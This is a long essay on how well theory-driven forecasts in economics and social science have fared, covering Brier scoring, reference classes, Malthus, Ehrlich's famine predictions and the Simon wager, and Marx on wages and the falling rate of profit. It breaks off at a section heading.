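# The Track Record of Theory-Driven Forecasts in Economics and Social Science

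## What a theory-driven forecast is and how to score one

A theory-driven forecast is a claim about the future derived from a general account of how something works, rather than from past frequencies or a judgement about the single case. Thomas Malthus, for example, predicted recurring hunger from the way populations grow. Karl Marx predicted revolution from falling profits, and in the late 1960s Milton Friedman predicted that attempts to hold unemployment down would lead to rising inflation.

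How often theory-driven forecasts come true matters beyond the history of economics because some of the best-known arguments about advanced artificial intelligence have the same form. They start from a general account of how goal-seeking agents behave and end with a claim about systems more capable than any that exist. If confident reasoning of this type has mostly failed when applied to society, that is some reason to discount it when applied to AI, though how much depends on why it failed.

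Theory-driven forecasts are hard to count because nobody keeps a register of them and people remember the spectacular ones. Even a single forecast can be hard to score, since it may depend on conditions that never came about, or be right about the direction but wrong about the date by decades.

### Theoretical, statistical and judgemental forecasts

Suppose unemployment is 5% and a finance ministry wants a forecast for next year. A theory-driven forecaster might reason that the central bank has raised interest rates, that more expensive credit will lead firms and households to spend less, that firms with fewer sales will hire fewer people, and that unemployment will therefore rise, perhaps to 7%. A statistical forecaster might find from several decades of data that the rate has usually moved about halfway back to its long-run average within a year. If that average is 6%, she forecasts 5.5%,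 without needing to explain why the rate moves this way. A judgemental forecaster might be an official who has watched the labour market for twenty years, has just spoken to several large employers, and settles on "a little under 6%" without being able to write down the rule he used.

Diebold (1998), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, calls theory-based forecasting structural and statistical forecasting nonstructural. He argues that structural forecasting rises and falls with the theory behind it. It retreated when Keynesian theory, which explains employment by total spending, went into decline, while nonstructural forecasting, which relies on correlations, kept improving.

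In practice, forecasters mix these approaches. Kahneman and Tversky, in *Intuitive prediction* (online edition 2013), point out that even forecasts produced by a mathematical model involve opinion and intuition. The theoretical forecaster above had to decide which theory fitted the moment and how strongly firms would react to more expensive credit, and the theory itself may not have settled either question. So when a theory-driven forecast fails, the cause may be the forecaster's judgement.

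One advantage of theory over the historical record is that it can be applied to cases without precedent. John Stuart Mill (1844), in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*, argued that anyone who knows human nature can infer that a despotic king will abuse his power, and that this inference would be just as certain if no absolute king had ever lived. He also held that theory is the only route to general truths in social questions. To learn from experience alone whether trade restrictions make a nation poorer, he argued, one would need two nations alike in everything except their trade policy, and no such pair will ever exist.

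### Conditional predictions and prophecies

"If the central bank raises interest rates by two points and nothing else changes, unemployment will rise" is a conditional forecast. It fails only if the conditions hold and unemployment does not rise. If the bank leaves rates alone, the forecast is untested. "Unemployment will rise next year" is unconditional, so it fails if unemployment does not rise next year, whatever the bank does.

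The philosopher Karl Popper based his attack on grand historical forecasting on the difference between conditional and unconditional predictions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* reconstructs his argument, the natural sciences typically offer conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". They can make an unconditional prediction, which Popper called a prophecy, only by adding the statement that X is in fact the case. Astronomers can do this for eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is, in Popper's words, "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". Human society is open to all sorts of outside disturbance and does not repeat itself, so nobody is in a position to say that the conditions will hold in fifty years. Popper concluded that success in predicting eclipses gives no reason to expect success in predicting revolutions.

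He also argued that people who forecast history confuse laws with trends. A law is universal, but a trend, such as a century of rising output, lasts only as long as the circumstances that produced it, so it cannot by itself support a prediction. He argued too that history is unpredictable in principle, because the growth of knowledge shapes it and no society can know today what it will discover tomorrow.

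Popper's argument from knowledge proves less than he wanted. It rules out a complete forecast of history, but many narrower forecasts do not depend on future discoveries. A demographer can say roughly how many sixty-year-olds a country will have in thirty years, since those people are already alive. Social systems also vary in how isolated and stable they are. The philosopher Richard Hudelson replied in 1980 that Marx, Popper's chief target, did not confuse trends with laws in the way alleged, and that Popper had not shown laws of social development to be impossible. Popper argued from principle, but finding out how badly social forecasts do requires checking their records.

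When a predicted event doesn't happen, the forecaster can claim afterwards that the forecast was always conditional, or describe the conditions so vaguely that nobody can tell whether they held. This defence is valid only if the original text stated the condition in terms that a reader at the time could have checked.

### Tendencies and auxiliary assumptions

Mill thought that most bad generalising about society came from predicting a result when the theory supports only a tendency towards it, "a power acting with a certain intensity in that direction". He gave the example of a balloon. Its rise would contradict a law that heavy bodies always fall, but it is consistent with the law that they tend to fall, because gravity still pulls on the balloon while the air pushes harder the other way. A tendency law is a claim that a force pushes in one direction, although other forces may offset it.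 Higher interest rates may tend to raise unemployment even in a year when an export boom brings it down, because unemployment would have fallen further without the rate rise.

Thinking of causes as tendencies is sensible, but it is a dangerous way to defend a forecast, because a tendency alone is compatible with any outcome. To get from "X pushes unemployment up" to "unemployment will rise", the forecaster must also estimate the size of X's effect and of the effects opposing it. Physicists can do this for the balloon. Mill hoped that social scientists would learn to do the same with what he called disturbing causes, much as engineers learned to calculate friction after first guessing at it. Where nobody has measured the opposing effects, any confidence in the forecast comes from something other than the theory.

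Mill thought that careful thinkers usually go wrong by overlooking a cause, which is harder to guard against than false premises or bad logic. Even if every premise is true and every inference valid, one missing cause can make the conclusion worthless for the case at hand. He thought the danger was greatest for people with broad, philosophical views, who focus on what all cases have in common, and that people tend to mistake a system's neatness for evidence that it is true. His remedy was to compare predictions with events, because a discrepancy is often the only sign that a cause is missing.

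Every forecast from theory needs auxiliary assumptions, meaning premises outside the core theory, such as a constant birth rate or a government that does not change its policy. If a theory T and assumptions A, B and C together imply an event, and the event does not occur, then at least one of the four is false, but we cannot tell which from the failure alone.

The standard illustration is the discovery of Neptune. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory implied. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, dropped the assumption that all the planets were known, and calculated where another one must be. Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but none was found, because Newton's theory was itself wrong. The two cases looked alike before anyone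 searched. The philosopher Imre Lakatos used the Neptune story to argue that no single test can refute a major theory. If Galle had seen nothing, astronomers could have blamed the atmosphere or an asteroid belt hiding the planet. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Popper granted that an observation may be mistaken or a background assumption faulty, but he rejected repairs whose only purpose is to rescue the theory. Adams and Le Verrier's repair easily meets that standard because it also predicted where astronomers would find a new planet.

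In the social cases, a failed forecast does not refute the theory behind it, and defenders can fairly ask which premise was wrong. But someone who relied on the forecast is no better off for learning that the core theory survived. Relying on several premises also lowers the confidence a forecaster can claim. If a forecast needs five independent premises and the forecaster rates each at 90%, the probability that all five hold is only about 59% (0.9^5). This figure is not exact, because the premises may be correlated and the event may come about by another route, but it is far below the 90% that inspecting the premises one at a time would suggest.

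### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

One can score probability forecasts on calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can have either without the other. Calibration is the match between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

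Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to say anything other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what people now call the Brier score. For each event, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the gap, and average over all events. Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. (Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and for "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

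Suppose that six of ten events happen. Someone who says 90% every time has a gap of 0.1 on the six that happen and 0.9 on the four that do not. The squares are 0.01 and 0.81, so the score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. Someone who says 60% every time scores (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. Other habits do better or worse on the same ten events:

| Probability stated | Brier score |
|---|---|
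| 100% every time | 0.40 |
| 90% every time | 0.33 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 |
| 60% every time | 0.24 |
| 80% for five events, of which four happen; 40% for the other five, of which two happen | 0.20 |

The forecaster who said 90% for every event was on the right side of 50% for most of them, but still scored worse than the one who always said 50%. If events happen with frequency q and a forecaster always says f, the average score is q(1 − q) + (f − q)². When q is 0.6, the first term is 0.24, and a forecaster can reduce it only by telling likelier events from less likely ones. The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong number, which is 0.3 squared, or 0.09, for the forecaster who said 90%. It is zero only when f equals q, so forecasters score best by stating the probability they believe. The last forecaster in the table scores below 0.24 because she can tell the events apart to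 some degree.

Brier's data include a group of real forecasters who showed discrimination but poor calibration. They could tell wet periods from dry ones, but they were much too sure of the wet ones. In 85 rain forecasts, rain fell in 7% of the cases where they gave a probability below 20%, and in only half of the cases where they gave 80% or more.

Unlike weather forecasters, most social theorists gave no probabilities. They wrote that something "will" happen, which read literally is the 100% in the table, though few would have accepted a bet on those terms. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem in his test of expert forecasters by making them state probabilities in advance. Even a well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% is wrong one time in ten, so a single famous hit or miss is weak evidence for or against a theorist.

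### Benchmarks, and errors of direction, size and date

A forecast's score means little without a benchmark, a simple rule that the forecast must beat to show skill. Brier used the usual frequency of rain. Ten of his forecasts, covering a spell in which it rained three times, scored 0.19 on his doubled scale. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored a worse 0.42, so the forecasts showed skill. For a quantity such as unemployment, the usual benchmark is a forecast of no change.

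If the rate comes in at 5.4%, the theorist who forecast a rise from 5% to 7% is right about the direction but 1.6 points too high, while a forecast of no change is off by only 0.4. Whether his forecast counts as a success depends on what he claimed and how people used it. It helps a minister who only needs to know whether to expect a rise, but a minister who budgets for 7% would be better off using last year's rate.

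A theory is not shown to be false when its forecasts are less accurate than a benchmark's. David Hendry, in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, reports that when the distributions of economic variables shift, forecasting methods with no causal content can do better than a causal model that described the earlier data correctly. One reason is that a rule that uses the latest value as its forecast catches up after the shift, while the model keeps forecasting a return to the old average.

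Dates cause the most argument. In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a school textbook on decision making. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the members' private estimates of the time needed clustered around two years, with none above two and a half. The book took eight more years. The forecast that they would finish was correct, but by then the education ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book. A forecast with no date is worse, because nothing can count against it.

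### Reference class and outside view

Kahneman asked Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert on the same team, about comparable projects. Fox recalled that about 40% of such teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, although a few minutes earlier his own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. Those other teams are a reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely a new claim is to be right. Taking the outside view means judging a claim by how similar claims fared rather than by its own argument.

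Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the result a fluke, not evidence for the method. He claims only that a properly chosen reference class gives a rough estimate, which forecasters should then adjust for the details of the case. The method therefore depends on choosing the right class. Fox had an obvious one, since other teams had written curricula from scratch. The choice is much less obvious for a forecast from a general theory. With advanced AI, for example, people disagree about whether the arguments belong with those of social theory or with those of physics.

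## Population growth against food supply: Malthus and Ehrlich

A reference class of theory-driven forecasts would probably begin with Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman who became one of the first professional economists. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), he disputed writers who believed that reason and better institutions would free mankind from want, arguing that population growth would always bring want back.

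### The Malthusian model

Malthus held that a population with enough to eat and no other restraint doubles every twenty-five years. He argued that food grows more slowly, because farmers must bring worse land into use or get more from the land they have. He assumed that food production could rise every twenty-five years by an amount equal to the world's entire output in his day, which he thought was more than any human effort could achieve. If both series start at 1, population goes 1, 2, 4, 8 and food goes 1, 2, 3, 4. Malthus calculated that population would stand to food as 512 to 10 after two and a quarter centuries and as 4,096 to 13 after three.

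Malthus did not expect population and food to reach those numbers, since 256 people cannot live on food for 9. Population would be held down long before then, either because people married late and had fewer children or because more of them died. He forecast instead that no gain in living standards would last. Better harvests would mean more surviving children, more children would mean more workers on the same land, and wages would fall back to subsistence, the level at which a population just replaces itself.

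Economists now usually write Malthus's model without his geometric and arithmetic series. Suppose that food output on a fixed area of land is proportional to the square root of the number of families working it. Output per family is then A/√N, where N is the number of families and A measures the quality of farming technique. Suppose also that the number of families grows when each has more than 1 unit of food and shrinks when each has less. If A is 10, the population settles at 100 families. If an invention then raises A to 11, each family at first has 1.1 units, so the population grows until there are 121 families with 1 unit each. The 10% improvement in technique has raised the population by 21% and left food per family unchanged.

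The Malthusian conclusion requires that population grow faster when people have more to eat, and that inventions raise food output too slowly to keep up with the added population. Malthus himself assumed that the food supply grows by fixed amounts, which is one way to meet the second condition, but any sufficiently slow rate of improvement will do.

### Where the model held and where it broke

Malthus's model predicts that pre-industrial places with better land or techniques were more crowded than others but no richer. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this across countries for the years 1 to 1500. To separate cause from effect, they looked for differences in land productivity and technology that did not result from population or income. They report that both raised population density significantly, and neither had a significant effect on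 the standard of living.

The finding about population density is firmer than the one about income, because income estimates for the Middle Ages are rough and noisy data make it easy to miss a real effect. Still, it is hard to explain why better technology would make a country more populous but no richer without something like Malthus's mechanism. For those fifteen centuries, his theory implied roughly the same forecast for living standards as the simplest benchmark, "no change", which was very hard to beat.

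The relation then broke down. In *From Stagnation to Growth*, Galor (2004) describes economic history as a transition from Malthusian stagnation to sustained growth, and calls explaining that transition one of the most significant challenges for growth economists. The transition was beginning in Britain at about the time Malthus wrote.

Both of Malthus's premises failed. His food series, which started at 1 in 1798, would have reached 10 in 2023, an increase he had thought out of reach. By then farmers were feeding about eight times as many people as in 1798, and feeding them better, so the actual increase was of the same order. Our World in Data (2025), a research site that compiles long-run statistics, reports that English farmers now grow about ten times as much on the same land as they did before a four-century rise in productivity, and that average yields worldwide have tripled in six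 decades.

But if population had doubled every twenty-five years, a tenfold rise in food would have fallen far short. Malthus's illustrative starting figure of one billion would have become 512 billion by 2023, when the actual population was about eight billion. Death rates fell for most of the period, so population would have grown far more if birth rates had not also fallen steeply. Beginning in the late nineteenth century, couples in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, the opposite of what Malthus's model implies. By the 1930s the American economist Alvin Hansen was worried about too few births. Worldwide, women had about five children each in the 1960s and have a little over two today.

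Malthus allowed that people might postpone marriage, but he thought they did so mainly because they feared poverty. He did not foresee couples who could easily feed six children and chose to have two. One explanation growth economists favour is that faster technical change made schooling more valuable, so parents had fewer children and spent more on each. Nobody in 1798 had the data to learn this. Malthus's theory fitted the world he knew quite well, but that world was about to undergo a regime change, meaning a change in behaviour that altered the old relation between income and family size.

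### *The Population Bomb*

Paul Ehrlich had much less excuse than Malthus, since by 1968 births had been falling in rich countries for decades. He was an entomologist at Stanford University, known to colleagues for his work on how butterflies and flowering plants evolve together. As a student he had read *Road to Survival* (1948), in which William Vogt argued that humans are subject to the same biological laws as other species, and that a species' population crashes when it exhausts its resources. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, Ehrlich and his wife Anne drafted *The Population Bomb* from his lecture notes in about three weeks.

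Ehrlich's reasoning resembled Malthus's, but he also predicted when famine would come. World population was growing at about 2% a year, which doubles it in about thirty-five years. Ehrlich did not believe that farmers in poor countries could double their output that fast, and he thought it was too late for lower birth rates to close the gap. He therefore opened *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and wrote that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate." A later edition extended the period to the 1970s and 1980s.

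Others shared Ehrlich's view. In 1965 *The New Republic* had announced that the famine had already started, and the US ambassador to India, Chester Bowles, had warned a Senate subcommittee of a colossal catastrophe. In 1967 the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* They proposed that the United States ration its food aid by triage and give none to countries they considered past saving, including India.

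Famines did occur in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Cambodia, parts of Africa and elsewhere. The British economist Stephen Devereux put the deaths at four to five million, most of them due to war. Even if "hundreds of millions" means only two hundred million, the forecast was at least forty times too high. Ehrlich went further in a 1970 interview quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Didn't the First Earth Day's Predictions Come True?*, saying that at least 100 to 200 million people a year would starve to death over the next ten years. That adds up to one or two billion deaths, 200 to 500 times Devereux's count. Famine also killed fewer people in the 1970s than in the 1960s, which began during the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, when tens of millions died under Mao's Great Leap Forward.

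Hunger short of famine also declined. About one person in four was hungry when *The Population Bomb* came out and about one in ten half a century later, while the population more than doubled. These shares imply that the number of hungry people fell less sharply, from roughly 900 million to somewhat under 800 million, but the outcome was still far from the forecast.

Ehrlich said that readers had mistaken the famine "scenarios" in his book for predictions. This defence is fair for the imagined futures in the middle of the book, which he labelled as possibilities. It does not apply to the book's opening lines, or to his 1970 statement to CBS News that "the end" would come within fifteen years, by which he meant an utter breakdown of the planet's capacity to support humanity.

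The most damaging fact for Ehrlich's forecast is that the remedy was already working when he wrote in 1968. In the 1940s Mexico imported half the grain it needed. Its agriculture ministry and the Rockefeller Foundation brought in American biologists, among them Norman Borlaug, who bred wheat with bigger kernels and shorter stems. By 1963 Mexico was exporting wheat. Breeders did the same for rice, and by 1980 wheat yields had doubled in Pakistan and in India, which the Paddocks would have abandoned. A forecaster in 1968 could have looked at Mexico and asked how likely other poor countries were to copy it, so the Green Revolution, as it is now called, was not the kind of unforeseeable development Popper had in mind.

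Ehrlich's evidence was thinner. His book begins with a taxi ride through a crowded Delhi slum in 1966, which he said taught him the feel of overpopulation. Delhi then had about 2.8 million people, compared with about 8 million in Paris. Sunita Narain, who heads a research centre in Delhi, told Smithsonian Magazine that most of the city's new residents were migrants, drawn by jobs in factories the government had placed nearby. Migration was the overlooked cause, in Mill's sense. The crowding was real, but Ehrlich already had a theory that explained it, so he had no reason to ask where the people came from.

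### The wager with Julian Simon

The economist Julian Simon also forecast from a general theory. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives people a reason to find more of it, use less, or invent a substitute. He argued that prices should therefore not rise in the long run. He challenged Ehrlich, who had once said he would take even money that England would not exist in the year 2000, in the journal *Social Science Quarterly*. Simon offered to bet $10,000 that raw material prices would not rise, and let his opponent choose the materials and the length of the bet.

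Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, accepted. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and set the bet to run from September 1980 to September 1990. Simon cut the stake to $1,000, which saved his opponents more than $5,000, according to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?*. On paper they bought $200 worth of each metal. If the metals were worth more after ten years, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they were worth less, Ehrlich would.

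All five metals fell in price. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) reports that, on annual average prices, tin and tungsten each fell by more than 60%, copper by around 20%, and nickel and chromium only a little. Ehrlich sent a cheque for the $576.07 he owed, with a sheet of metal prices and no note, according to *The Bet* (Weeks, 2014), a review of the historian Paul Sabin's book of the same name.

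Sabin attributes only part of the fall in prices to the process Simon described. Copper fell as Simon's theory implies, because high prices had drawn investors into mining and telephone companies began replacing copper wire with optical fibre. Tin fell because an international cartel collapsed, not because human ingenuity overcame scarcity. Simon would still have won without tin, since the other four metals also fell, but prices over ten years depend on cartels, strikes and recessions as well as on how much metal is left.

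Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, re-ran the Simon–Ehrlich bet on the same five metals for every ten-year interval between 1900 and 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 intervals, with an average gain of 12.8%, and the decade of the actual bet was one of his fifteen worst. He would also have won 59.5% of the 25-year intervals. Emmett and Grabowski (2022), in *Better lucky than good*, treated the metals as an investment portfolio. They found that someone using only information available in 1980 would have expected Ehrlich to win more often than not if he chose his holdings carefully.

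These results show that Simon was lucky in his decade, not that metals were running out. The 99 intervals overlap, so they amount to only about eleven separate decades. The terms of the bet also favoured Ehrlich even if prices had no trend, because a price can rise by more than 100% but cannot fall by more than 100%. If one metal's price doubles while another's halves, $200 of each becomes $400 and $100, and the basket gains 25% even though the two metals may only have swapped prices. When Our World in Data scored each metal separately over the calendar decades since 1900, each man won about half of the bets. Over the whole period most of the prices ended close to where they began, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel.

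Lawn (2010) argues in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that a price reflects how scarce one resource is relative to others, so it cannot show whether resources as a whole are dwindling. This is a fair criticism of Ehrlich for agreeing to bet on prices, though it leaves open how anyone would measure absolute scarcity. Ehrlich dismissed the loss. He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says that all is well as he passes the tenth floor, according to Donella Meadows, a co-author of the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*.

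### The second bet

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon fifteen new bets, at $1,000 each, on conditions they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004. The list included higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, less cropland per person, a smaller fish catch per person, more deaths from AIDS and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity. Simon refused, saying the offer was like answering a forecast of better performances at the next Olympics with a bet on the state of the track.

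Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again?*, worked out in two papers what would have happened. The abstracts seem to pull in different directions, with *Care to Wager Again?* favouring Ehrlich for the first ten years and Simon on the longer view. The scores, which the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, explain the difference:

| Period | Ehrlich and Schneider win | Simon wins | Unclear |
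|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 to 2004, as offered | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Extended to the latest data | 9 | 3 | 3 |

Ehrlich would have won easily on the terms offered. Desrochers and colleagues nonetheless conclude that Simon's optimism was largely right, basing this less on the longer period than on the welfare measures Simon had said he preferred. Average life expectancy was 72.6 years in 2018, which was 6.5 years more than in 1994, and 2.6 years of that gain had come by 2004. Calories per person also rose, as did fish per person once farmed fish are counted. Skin cancer was the only measure Simon suggested that went against him.

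Neither scorecard tests much theory. Ehrlich and Schneider had mostly listed trends that were already under way, so a forecaster with no theory who predicted that each trend would continue would have scored about as well. Some items were nearly certain to come true, since cropland per person falls almost automatically when population grows. Simon's preferred measures had also been improving for decades. The eleven wins do count against one of Simon's claims, if he meant it literally. The Ehrlichs, quoted in Bet On It's *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?*, said they wanted him to retract an assertion that all trends in material or environmental welfare were positive.

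Ehrlich died in March 2026, aged 93, and the obituaries retold the story of the wager. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet*, written in response by a friend of thirty years, argues that in many respects Ehrlich won. It reports that Ehrlich admitted he had not known enough economics in 1980 to see how strongly markets push commodity prices down. He came to think that the real danger lay in public goods, such as a stable climate and clean air, which nobody buys or sells, so no price rises as they run short. This explains the results of both bets rather well, but it does not help defend *The Population Bomb*. The forecast that made Ehrlich famous was about food, which is bought and sold, and on his own later view markets work for such goods.

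### Averted or only delayed?

Ehrlich's defenders often say that his warning helped prevent the disaster. Supporting this claim would require evidence that people acted because of the warning, and that they did enough, early enough, to matter. For pollution, the evidence is good. Sabin argues that the alarm around the first Earth Day in 1970 strengthened the campaign for air and water laws, though it had no such effect on energy or minerals. American regulators then phased out leaded petrol, and the share of children with elevated lead in their blood fell from 88% in the late 1970s to under 1%. A forecast that lead poisoning would worsen "if nothing changes" would have been a good conditional forecast whose condition did not hold.

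The famine forecast is different because it was unconditional. Ehrlich wrote that nothing could prevent the rise in deaths. Fear of hunger had moved Mexico's government to act in the 1940s, too early for his book to have prompted the new wheat. He did influence birth control, often with ugly results. Governments and aid agencies were already alarmed, and statements like his added to the pressure for programmes that tied officials' pay to the number of contraceptive devices they fitted or, in India, denied water and ration cards to people who refused sterilisation. Indian authorities sterilised more than eight million people in 1975 alone. Yet fewer births could have done little to avert a famine in the 1970s, because each birth prevented would have saved only an infant's food. Ehrlich himself wrote in 1969 that most of those who would die had already been born. It is also unclear whether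 the pressure explains the long fall in fertility, which was about as steep in Brazil, where the government ran no comparable national programme.

The other defence is that the limits are real and larger harvests have only delayed the famines. Borlaug, accepting the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, called his own success a breathing space that would not last unless people also curbed population growth. Growth has since fallen from about 2% a year to under 1%, and the United Nations expects the population to peak late this century at a little over ten billion, about a quarter above today's figure. Since the population is no longer expected to keep doubling, defenders of the forecast have to argue that farmers cannot feed the additional people, or cannot sustain what they grow already, perhaps because of exhausted soils, falling water tables or a hotter climate.

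Evidence that population growth is outrunning food supply would be yields that stall across several major crops, a lasting rise in the real price of food, or a fall in calories per person that war does not explain. One bad decade would not be enough, just as one decade of falling metal prices did not prove Simon right. Fifty years after *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich told Smithsonian Magazine that a rise in the death rate was still much the more likely outcome, but he gave no date this time, so the claim cannot be scored.

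## Marx on wages, profits and revolution

Karl Marx also expected capitalism to hold wages down, but he rejected Malthus's view that the birth rate of the poor was the cause and blamed machinery instead. He argued that employers compete by replacing workers with machines. The displaced workers form what he called an industrial reserve army, and their need for jobs keeps wages from rising even when output grows rapidly.

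Marx derived three forecasts from this account of competition: workers would become more miserable, the rate of profit would fall, and workers in the most advanced economies would overthrow capitalism. Each forecast needs its own test, though people often treat the three as a single prophecy. Wages can fall while profits rise, and workers can revolt when neither is happening.

### Growing misery

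Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that as a few great capitalists take over the rest, there "grows the mass of misery, oppression, slavery, degradation, exploitation". Readers have disagreed ever since about whether he meant absolute impoverishment, in which workers can buy less than before, or relative impoverishment, in which they receive a smaller share of what they produce, even if they can buy more.

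Marx had worked out the relative version in the 1840s. In *Wage Labour and Capital* he supposed that the price of everything workers need falls by two-thirds while the daily wage falls from three shillings to two. The worker can now buy twice as much, but the employer's profit has risen by a shilling, and Marx concluded that the worker's social position had worsened. The *Communist Manifesto*, which he and Friedrich Engels published in 1848, points to the absolute version, in which the modern labourer "sinks deeper and deeper" as industry advances and ends as a pauper. *Capital* also claims that the worker's lot must grow worse "be his payment high or low", which no wage data could disprove.

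In 1848 the absolute version came close to describing Britain. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after Engels, who had described it in his 1845 book on the English working class. Between 1780 and 1840 output per worker rose by 46% but real wages by only 12%, and real wages did not grow in the three decades after 1800. The pattern changed at about the time Engels was writing. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%, so a British worker in 1900 could buy about two and a half times as much as one in 1780. The forecast of absolute impoverishment failed, since wages had already been rising for some twenty years when *Capital* came out and rose much further in the twentieth century.

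The relative version was more accurate, at least at first. On Allen's figures, labour received about 60% of British national income in the late eighteenth century and about half in the mid-nineteenth, while capital's share more than doubled, from 20% to over 40%. By about 1900 labour had regained its earlier share, but that share fell again before the First World War.

Even the early fall in labour's share is disputed. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, used newer data and found that the share changed little. He agrees that workers' purchasing power lagged behind output, but finds that wages measured against the prices of what firms sold kept pace with productivity. If so, workers lost out because the goods they bought became more expensive relative to the goods they made, and employers did not gain at their expense.

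Economists using conventional national accounts have documented a fall in labour's share of world income over the past few decades. Rotta and Kumar (2023), in *Was Marx right?*, estimated the share for 43 countries using Marx's definitions and found a smaller fall, of 2.8 percentage points between 2000 and 2014. The share fell in rich countries and rose in China, whose weight in world output was growing fast. Labour's share has fallen, risen and fallen again, so a theory that implies a steady decline fits only parts of that history.

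Allen's explanation for the end of the pause shows where Marx's argument failed. The inventions of the industrial revolution increased the demand for capital, which raised profits. Capitalists saved and invested much of those profits, and by the middle of the century the capital stock had caught up with what the new technology required. From then on wages rose with productivity. Marx knew that capitalists reinvest their profits, but he expected the new machines to keep replenishing the pool of unemployed workers. Allen's account comes from a model he calibrated to British data, and other historians put more weight on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain. None of these explanations implies that wage stagnation should have continued.

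Working hours have fallen since the 1840s, which weakens the defence that Marx's forecast was about toil and subordination as well as pay. Factory workers then commonly worked sixty hours a week or more, while Rotta and Kumar estimate that the average in the richest countries today is usually under thirty. Subordination is harder to measure.

### The falling rate of profit

Marx drafted his argument about profits in 1864 and 1865, and Engels published it in 1894, eleven years after Marx's death. Marx defined the rate of profit as r = s/(c + v), where c (constant capital) is what employers spend on machines and materials, v (variable capital) is what they spend on wages, and s (surplus value) is the value that workers add beyond their wages. He held that only labour creates new value, while machines pass on their own cost. As employers mechanise, c grows relative to v, and the profit from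 each worker is spread over more capital.

The starting row below is Marx's own example from *Capital Vol. III*. The other rows show what happens when employers double their spending on machines and materials.

| c | v | s | c/v | s/v | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 160 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 1 | 11% |
| 160 | 20 | 40 | 8 | 2 | 22% |

In this example, mechanisation cuts the profit rate almost in half if surplus value stays at 20, and raises it slightly if surplus value doubles. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by v gives r = (s/v)/(c/v + 1), so the rate falls only if c/v + 1 grows by a larger proportion than s/v. Here c/v + 1 rises from 5 to 9, so surplus value would have to rise from 20 to 36 to keep the profit rate at 20%.

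Surplus value can easily rise in this way. For example, 20 workers might each add 2 in value and receive 1 in wages. If better machinery makes food and clothing a third cheaper, employers can pay each worker a third less without reducing what the worker consumes. The same wage bill of 20 then hires 30 workers, who add 60 in value and leave a surplus of 40. Mechanisation therefore pushes up both ratios. The German Marx scholar Michael Heinrich objects that nothing in Marx's argument shows which must rise faster.

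In *Capital Vol. III*, Part III, Marx lists forces that slow the fall in the rate of profit, including longer hours, cheaper machinery, unemployment that holds wages down, and foreign trade. He concludes that "the law acts only as a tendency", with marked effects only in certain circumstances and over long periods, although one chapter earlier he had written that the rate "must constantly fall". The later version is a tendency law in Mill's sense, and Marx did not estimate the strength of the opposing forces.

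Monthly Review's *Response to Heinrich* (2014) includes a good argument from Marx's defenders about the very long run. Employers cannot take more in profit than the value their workers add. If 20 workers add 40 in value and work with machines and materials worth 80, the profit rate cannot exceed 50% even if the workers are paid nothing. If the machines and materials are worth 400, it cannot exceed 10%. Since the amount of machinery has no such limit, a large enough increase in it must eventually lower the profit rate.

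The arithmetic is right, but it requires the value of machinery per worker to keep growing, not just the quantity, and Marx lists cheaper machinery among the opposing forces. The Monthly Review contributor replies that productivity should grow about as fast in making machines as in making consumer goods, and that firms invest most at the top of a boom, when high wages make labour-saving equipment attractive. This is plausible, but it gives no date, so the profit rate could rise for a century without contradicting it. Marx may have lost confidence in the argument himself. Heinrich (2016), in *“Capital” after MEGA*, a study of the complete edition of Marx's manuscripts, reports that Marx questioned his earlier results on the falling rate of profit in the 1870s.

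### Okishio's theorem

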